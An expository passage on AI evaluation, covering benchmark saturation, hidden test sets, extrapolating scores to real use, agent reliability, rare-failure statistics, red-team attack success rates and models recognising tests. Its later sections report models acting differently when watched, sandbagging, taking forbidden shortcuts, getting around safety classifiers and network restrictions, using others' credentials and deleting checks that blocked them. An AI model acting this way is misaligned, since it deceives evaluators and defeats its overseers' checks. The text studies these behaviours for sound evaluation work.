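Rankings also become uninformative when scores crowd near the maximum, which is called saturation. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The corrections make an exact comparison difficult, but they probably explain at most a small part of the rise.

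Astra scored 97.6%, about one problem short of a perfect score. In item response theory, an item that a model has a 97.6% chance of solving gives about a tenth as much information as an equally discriminating item that it has an even chance of solving. Evaluators would therefore need about ten times as many of the easier items to measure the model equally well.

Saturation can happen without cheating, and it doesn't mean that models have mastered the subject. Astra, for example, solved only 3% of Adamczewski and Bloom's unsolved problems. Saturation is also common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 paper by Akhtar and colleagues that Koyejo cites, found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

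### Keeping the test secret

Developers will soon start preparing for a new, harder test if it is public. In July 2026 NIST announced a program called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which keeps its test data from developers. According to PYMNTS, developers can volunteer their models, and outside experts can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them. The program starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warns that the early results will come from few datasets, so nobody should assume they predict performance in other uses.

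Keeping test questions secret protects well against contamination, as long as they stay secret. If a tester sends them to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to record them. Secrecy protects less well against adaptive reuse, because a developer who can submit 50 versions of a model and see their exact scores can learn from the scores without seeing the questions. It does little about training on the test task. A developer who knows that the test covers genomics can train on genomics, which is welcome if the model really improves at it but still complicates comparisons between models.

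Outsiders can't check the items in a hidden test. Dan and colleagues could repair SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because they could read them. If a hidden test rejects correct answers, a developer sees only a low score and has to trust the operator's explanation. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, a useful benchmark must be public enough for people to adopt it but private enough that they can't game it.

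The firm could get some of both by drawing 400 tasks from its log, publishing a random 200 and hiding the rest. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally hard, which Recht and colleagues couldn't guarantee for their new images. If A later scores 80% on the public half and 68% on the hidden half, the gap is nearly three standard errors and probably comes from exposure to the public tasks. Outsiders can also audit the public half. If they find ten faulty tasks there, the firm should expect roughly ten in the hidden half, which it will have to find itself.

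## From test scores to behaviour in use

By hiding half of its tasks, the firm can detect memorized answers. But both halves come from last year's log, and the firm wants to know how A will do next year in the hands of its own engineers. Kane called this step extrapolation. Four things often change along the way:

- The mix of tasks. A test may consist mostly of short tasks when most of the work is long.
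- The users. Experts usually write test questions, and they know which details to include.
- The length of the work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, finishes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step ones.
- The standard of success. Automatic checks may pass a program that an engineer would reject.

### Correcting for the mix of tasks

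The mix of tasks is the easiest of these to correct for. Say that a model solves 95% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. If 80% of the tasks in a test are short, it scores

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%

If only 30% of the firm's work is short, the model should complete

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%

of that work, although nothing about the model has changed.

The corrected figure is less precise than the test score because it depends mostly on the smaller group of tasks. In a test of 200 tasks, the 40% comes from only 40 long tasks. The 95% interval is about ±4 points for the test score and ±11 points for the corrected figure. A firm that knows most of its tasks are long should put more long tasks in its test.

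Reweighting is sound only if the model's success rate on each kind of task is the same at work as in the test. Suppose the model solves 50% of long tasks with clear instructions and 20% of those with vague ones. If two-thirds of the long tasks in the test have clear instructions, its average on them is 40%. If only a third of the long tasks at work do, its average falls to 30%, and it completes 49.5% of all the work instead of 56.5%. The firm could also weight by clarity, but only if someone recorded which test tasks had clear instructions.

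The firm also can't reweight a kind of task that the test left out, such as database migrations. And both success rates depend on the test's harness, users and checks. If the firm's engineers write worse prompts than the test's users, or hold the work to a higher standard than the checks, both rates may fall, and reweighting won't correct for that.

### Sound studies that don't form a chain

Firms rarely have a single study that covers every step from a test to the results they care about, so they may combine a developer's benchmark score with someone else's study of human review. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that the combined conclusion can be unsupported even when each study is sound.

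In one of the paper's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers who review memos from an AI research tool catch 99% of invented citations. Both results can be correct while one reviewed memo in five has a serious defect. This happens if the tool fails to find a controlling case, one that the court has to follow, on 20% of requests. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers checked only the citations that were in the memos, so the two results together don't show that reviewed memos are nearly always right.

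According to Reynolds, two studies can be linked only if the first ends where the second begins. They must match in system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period, or someone must supply evidence that bridges the difference. Even when all five match, the analyst must carry over anything that changes the size of an effect, and account for uncertainty and for any data or models the studies share.

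Evaluators can easily miss a factor that changes the size of an effect. Imagine that a strong system and a weak one each draft 100 memos. Ten of the strong system's drafts are defective and 30 of the weak one's, and reviewers catch 36 of the 40. If this 90% catch rate applied to each system, we would expect one defective memo from the strong system and three from the weak one to get through. But perhaps the weak system mostly invents citations, which reviewers easily catch, while the strong one mostly leaves out relevant cases, which they often miss. They might catch 29 of the weak system's 30 defective memos and only seven of the strong system's ten. Three defective memos would then get through from the strong system and one from the weak one, the opposite of the prediction.

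In symbols, let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft and Z the state of the final memo. The correct prediction is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The shortcut replaces P(Z | D, B) with P(Z | D). In general, this is safe only if the benchmark score gives no further information about the outcome of review once we know the state of the draft.

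Reynolds accepts that Kane's approach can already accommodate these assumptions, so the paper's main contribution is a procedure for finding them. Its longest example uses invented results, which illustrate the procedure but can't show that it improves decisions. The problem does occur in practice. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or made-up statements) because the tools searched trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two of these tools.

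### Code that passes the tests but not review

METR (2026) measured how much the standard of success matters when evaluating AI-written code. It recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The four reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

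Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

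Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points, so nearly a third of it reflects standards that accepted human work also failed to meet. The adjustment is uncertain because, with only 47 human changes, the 68% could be off by about 13 points in either direction. METR's intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem. OpenAI's audit of failed tasks was unlikely to catch these. METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid change for only one of the 27 tasks involved.

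METR doesn't conclude that models are unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also couldn't run the usual automatic checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

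### People working with a model

By mid-2025 the leading models did better than experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. This raised the concern that the models could teach beginners dangerous laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial of how much the models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

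Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it.

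The other results suggest that AI gave some help. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI (p = 0.059). When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model combining the tasks gave an estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the trial can't rule out either, and it can't show what newer models would do.

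Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In one task, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practice with AI may not fully solve the problem, though, since people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

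The benchmarks compared a model with experts, while the trial compared beginners who had a model with beginners who had the internet. A model could beat experts at answering questions and still give beginners little help, if they can find the same answers online or if the hard part is the hands-on work.

Users made a clearer difference in a University of Oxford trial led by Andrew Bean, in which 1,298 members of the public had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms in a medical scenario and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance. Given the scenarios directly, three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used any other source they liked. Users often left out important details, and sometimes didn't take up a correct suggestion.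 Tests with simulated patients did not predict these problems. The models are now old, but newer ones also depend on what users tell them.

Experts can also gain less from a model than its scores suggest. In early 2025, when the best models solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to save time.

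METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown, and METR calls the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that gain the most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

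Asking people how much they gain avoids this problem, but they may overestimate. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The first estimate refers to the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both could be right, because the survey asked about value and the trial measured time, but METR suspects the survey answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group it studied.

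### Use that goes better than a test suggests

Tests can also understate what people achieve with a model. In practice, a programmer can point out a mistake and ask for another attempt, which METR's code review didn't allow. Faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified reject some work a user would be happy with.

Epoch AI looked at 7,524 changes that developers merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This suggests that some people now get far more from AI than the developers in METR's first trial did. But the hours are estimates from three AI models, and people who build a coding tool may be unusually good at using one. AI use also wasn't randomly assigned, so we can't tell how much the same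 people would have produced without it.

The biology trial also has a favorable result. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it. None of these findings compares a model's test score with its success rate in use, so they are weaker evidence that the two match than the code review is that they differ.

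### Unreliable systems and unreliable measurements

An agent's average score doesn't show whether people can depend on it. Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks five times each, and both succeed in 80% of their attempts. The first always solves the same 80 tasks, so a firm using it can give the other 20 to someone else. The second solves each task four times out of five, so it might fail on any of them.

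A Princeton team measured this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define the consistency of an agent's outcomes as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. This is one of twelve measures, which fall into four groups:

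- Consistency: does the agent get similar results, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: how much of its accuracy remains when someone rewords the instructions, changes a data format or makes a tool fail?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence show when it is likely to be right?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, such as charging a customer the correct amount, and how serious are the results?

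According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the study first covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The published version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. These models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench.

Reliability rose much less than accuracy over those two years. The overall score, which averages the first three groups, improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in other runs. Most coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

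The agents' stated confidence became more accurate on average, but that isn't always enough to make it useful. If an agent says it is 90% sure every time and is right 90% of the time, its confidence is accurate, but a user can't tell which tenth of its work to check. The agents' ability to tell likely successes from likely failures generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA.

The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so other agents built on the same models might be more or less reliable. The consistency scores are also slightly too high. With five attempts per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 0.2 on average rather than 0.

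How much an agent's failures matter depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone and fails unpredictably.

An unreliable agent is different from an unreliable test. An agent that passes a task half the time is unreliable, but an evaluator can measure that rate to within about three percentage points by running it 1,000 times. Another agent may give the same result every time it repeats a task, but if an evaluator tests it on only ten tasks and it passes eight, its success rate on all such tasks could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. More data would improve both measurements, but it wouldn't make the first agent more reliable.

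Errors in a test can also make an agent look unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct is marked wrong and appears overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability scores for nearly every agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends dividing up the variance in the results, as in a G study, to check whether one agent is really better or the tasks just happen to suit it.

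### Testing the step from test to use

Randomized trials are the best way to learn whether access to a model changes what people achieve, because random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects. They can still go wrong, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sorts the threats by the kind of validity they affect. The table gives an example of each from the trials above.

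| Kind of validity | What it asks | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the outcome capture what the claim is about? | METR measured time, but some developers said AI also changed the quality of the finished work |
| Internal | Did access to AI cause the difference? | One developer in METR's second trial finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI |
| External | Which people, tasks and models does the result apply to? | Hong and colleagues tested mostly undergraduates, with models from mid-2025 |
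| Statistical conclusion | Are the data strong enough for the claim? | Only nine people in the biology trial completed the core tasks |

The guidelines add a fifth principle, that outsiders should be able to see what the researchers did and repeat the analysis. This is harder with AI than with a drug, because a company may change or withdraw the model. Two new models even came out during the biology trial, and participants could use them. People in the control group may also use AI secretly. In the biology trial, four of the 76 admitted to using it occasionally, though leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

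The guidelines set a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. METR's first result would not have met it, because its confidence interval starts at a 2% slowdown.

Reducing one threat to validity sometimes increases another. METR could randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part, and the estimates would be less precise. METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their own but might make the work less realistic.

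A firm that only wants to know whether to use one system can often run a field test instead. Reynolds imagines a law firm that tries a research tool on two kinds of past requests, 200 of each, and has lawyers review the memos as usual. The firm will accept defects in at most 3% of the reviewed memos. For the first kind of request, one memo is still defective after review, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true defect rate is below 2.4%. For the second kind, 18 are defective, and the true rate is almost certainly above 5%. The firm can therefore use the tool for the first kind of request but not the second.

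With such a test, the firm no longer needs the argument from the benchmark, but the test doesn't confirm that argument. The tool has only one benchmark score, so the results can't show whether systems with higher scores produce fewer defects. To learn that, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests.

Before relying on A, the coding firm could run it in "shadow" for a month. A would receive the same requests as the engineers, but the firm would use only the engineers' changes. Other engineers would review both sets of changes without knowing who wrote them. This would test A on the firm's own mix of tasks and by the firm's own standard. It wouldn't show how engineers behave once they depend on A, since they might check its work less carefully after a few good weeks.

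The firm therefore needs to keep monitoring A after release and to record which kinds of task people give it. Suppose A is the model that solves 95% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. If engineers learn to avoid giving it long tasks, and the share of short ones rises from 30% to 90%, its success rate will climb from 56.5% to 89.5% even though the model has not improved. A new version of the model, a different prompt or a new kind of request is a reason to repeat the tests it affects. Reynolds also warns against substituting monitoring for pre-release tests when the stakes are high, because other people are then harmed before the faults are found.

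## Testing for safety: rare failures and systems that recognise tests

A firm that wants to find serious faults before release has to test for things that should never happen, which is harder than testing a capability. A few hundred correct programs show that system A can program, but a few hundred trials without a leaked password don't rule out a leak later.

### What 300 trials without a failure show

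Suppose A has the same chance p of leaking a password on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the chance of no leaks in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. A higher rate would make no leaks less likely, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 leaks in a million uses.

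For other numbers of trials n, the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. Doctors have the same problem with complications they haven't yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who recommended in 1995 that doctors report an upper limit in such cases.

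| Trials without a failure | Upper limit (95%) | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | Almost 0 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight sets of safety questions. Seven are large enough to put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts, but the largest set has only 2,100. Kaur concludes that such benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

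Kaur also calculates how far a result should shift someone's opinion. If a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts is 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Exactly one failure is still seven times as likely at the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. But if the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower one, so it is hardly any evidence for that rate.

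A single failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of passed tests could rule out. For something like help with a weapon, this may matter more than how often the model fails.

### Related prompts and determined attackers

The 1% limit assumes that the trials are independent and represent the ways people will use A. Safety tests usually break both assumptions.

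Benchmark makers often write many versions of one request. Suppose the firm's 300 prompts are 12 requests in 25 versions each, and A's answers to versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.1. The correction for related tasks is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the prompts give about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 3.4%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for rare events. If A responds the same way to all 25 versions of a request, the firm has in effect run only 12 trials, and the limit is 22%.

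Several answers to the same prompt are also related. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four of 328 cases, or 1.2%. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five answers to each of the 328 prompts but didn't publish the number of bad answers. If one bad answer was enough to count a prompt, between four and 20 of the 1,640 answers were bad, and a user's chance of getting one was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

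Developers' reports of zero can be just as hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at zero or near-zero results from several companies. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, and the model had 30 attempts at each, so neither number can go straight into the rule of three. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even less informative, because it could mean none out of ten or, after rounding, four out of a thousand.

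Attackers are a bigger problem because they choose their prompts. Suppose one phrasing always makes A reveal a password, and one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains it. A random sample of 300 ordinary prompts would almost certainly miss it, and the 1% limit would be correct for ordinary users. But once someone posts the phrasing online, attackers who use it will succeed every time.

Red-team testers imitate attackers by changing their approach after each refusal. A tester who tries 100 prompts has therefore completed one trial, since each prompt depends on what happened before. Kaur suggests judging a red-team campaign by how well it distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one (90% against 10%). If it breaks 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5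 times as likely (15% against 10%). Testers can estimate how often a campaign breaks unsafe models by running it on a model they know is unsafe, but Kaur says almost no developers publish the result.

### Scores that stand in for safety

Even a very large test counts things like refusals, not the harms people care about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and described their scores as proxies of proxies. Benchmark makers use a set of prompts or scenarios to stand in for safety, then a number to stand in for the consequences of the model's answers. Either proxy can fail. A model that refuses more of the prompts may not be safer elsewhere, and halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users.

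Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, using prepared material such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only two test for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. Most (79%) mainly report a pass or fail rate, and 68% test a single exchange instead of a conversation. Just 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the counts as rough.

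To get closer to real exposure, they propose multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real chats, these made up 0.05% and 5.93% of the queries. The estimated share of all queries that lead to a failure is then

- for self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 100,000
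- for sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 900 in 100,000

(The paper gives about 120 in 100,000 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The benchmark failure rates differ by a factor of seven, but the estimated exposures differ by a factor of about 800. These estimates still leave out severity, and one answer that helps someone hurt themselves could be worse than hundreds of sexual stories. Real requests may also be milder than those in the benchmark, and the model may handle them differently.

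Estimates like these can depend heavily on things other than the model. Yu and colleagues tested replies to teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the required standard 12.5% of the time, yet the estimated potential harm was 14 times as high for Sol. This was mainly because the calculation gave ChatGPT a 59% share of users and Claude 3%. A public health agency may need this estimate, but a parent choosing between the two models shouldn't conclude that Sol's replies are 14 times worse.

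### When two attack success rates are comparable

Red teams often publish an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two such rates can be meaningfully compared if both estimate the same quantity and both measure it validly. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

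Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success on each attempt. One team makes a single attempt at each request and reports 5%. Another makes 20 independent attempts at each request and counts a success if any of them works. It reports

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

for the same attack on the same system. The 64% also assumes that every request has the same 5% chance. If the attack always works on one request in 20 and never on the others, the single-attempt rate is 5%, and so is the best-of-20 rate. Readers therefore can't convert one rate into the other without results for each request.

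The 5% rate is relevant if the company closes an attacker's account after one attempt, and the best-of-20 rate if attackers can keep trying.

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 and 31% for a rival attack. They sampled 392 answers to each request for their own attack (eight at each of 49 settings) and picked the most promising, but sampled only one for the rival. If each attempt at a request had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success, so the comparison can't show that their attack is better.

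Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 49 samples at each setting. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness gave more requests a small chance of success on each attempt, and that chance added up over repeated attempts. In a different set of 160 requests, asking 50 times without any special attack succeeded for 83%. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

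Comparing two rates of the same kind can still mislead if the requests or the grading are poor. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests is little evidence of danger.

As with the coding tasks, a judge that makes different kinds of errors on different systems can distort the comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both. In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge grades 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it reports success rates of 60% and 46%.

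### How evaluators measure recognition of tests

People often behave differently when someone is watching, so an inspection may be poor evidence of what happens on an ordinary day. The same problem can arise in testing AI systems if their behavior depends on signs that they are being tested. This can happen without any wish to deceive, because training may have rewarded certain behavior in situations that look like tests.

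Evaluators can measure how well models recognise tests by asking them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses. It asked them up to five questions about each record, such as whether its main purpose was to get a useful result or to evaluate the model. The score was the chance that a model would rank a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company.

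These scores depend partly on which model took part in the real conversations. In one experiment, every judge found those with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, and the model in the conversation explained 11% of the variation in the answers. A question that worked well with one judge could do little better than chance with another. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting, but this assumes that the model answers honestly.

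Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that such remarks had increased from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate than in its earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as US models within months.

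Written remarks give only a lower limit on how often a model recognises tests, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. Researchers therefore also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of any of six models. The models therefore process the two kinds of prompt differently, but the difference might have little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of recognition in about 29% of audit scenarios.

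Measures of how often models recognise tests can disagree. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than other recent models, but an automated audit suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the audit was wrong.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Other experiments have found large effects. In one, described by Fadelli in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, ten mostly older models followed a rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring them. The average increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points,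 depending on the model.

The effect can also change from one version of a model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most of the other tasks built to tempt it, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task. peralice calls the work very tentative.

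A model can recognise a test and still look less safe in it than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 23% of real ones.

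A model's guess about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. It succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that it should respect the warnings, but only 23% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would mean ignoring the warnings. The researchers matched the test cases with real ones only roughly, and the wrong guesses may not have caused the failures, since the cases that led to wrong guesses may have been harder.

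### What remains of the evidence

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. If it completes 300 trials without a failure, only 60 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on its failure rate in those cases, instead of 1%. If it recognises every test, the trials put no limit on its failure rate in real use. Discarding the trials in which the model mentions a test doesn't fix this, because it may recognise a test without saying so. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an overall judgment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

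A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities may deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Genuine success still shows that the model has the skill, but a failure could also mean that it is hiding the skill.

An evaluator can compare the result with A's score on harmless problems of similar difficulty. If A solves 80% of those but only 20% of the dangerous ones, it might be holding back. But its developer might also have removed dangerous material from its training data, so the gap justifies investigation but doesn't prove sandbagging. Light fine-tuning on similar problems could then help show whether A already had the skill.

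Models are less likely to recognise more realistic tests. OpenAI warns that realism has limits, because models can notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses even when the rest of a test comes from real conversations. Later models may also recognise tests that earlier ones did not. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with new ones from the model under test, but traces of the original model's style still affected the results. They recommend publishing how recognisable each safety test is along with its scores. Even a perfectly realistic test would cover only the situations its makers had thought of.

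Researchers with access to a model's internals can weaken the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* explains that when Anthropic did this with the model, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic's tests may therefore have overstated how well the model would resist misuse in practice. But considering whether a request is a test may also be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do so with real users too. The intervention also reduced the model's written mentions of tests more than its unstated recognition of them, so it can't show for certain how the model would act if it didn't suspect a test at all.

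Data from real use avoid the artificial setting of a test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model in July, internal monitoring found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. That could still mean almost 100 cases in every million outputs. The rate also includes only detected cases, so if the monitoring catches one case in five, 20 detected cases imply about 100 real ones. Users may also treat a model differently from a company's own staff, and a harm that only a determined attacker would attempt might not appear in the data for months.

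Evaluators can look for such harms with adversarial audits, in which AI agents search hard for ways to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's audits have found models using other people's credentials and deleting checks that blocked their progress. But as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes, such audits don't show how often models do this in real use, because the results depend on the auditors' access and resources.

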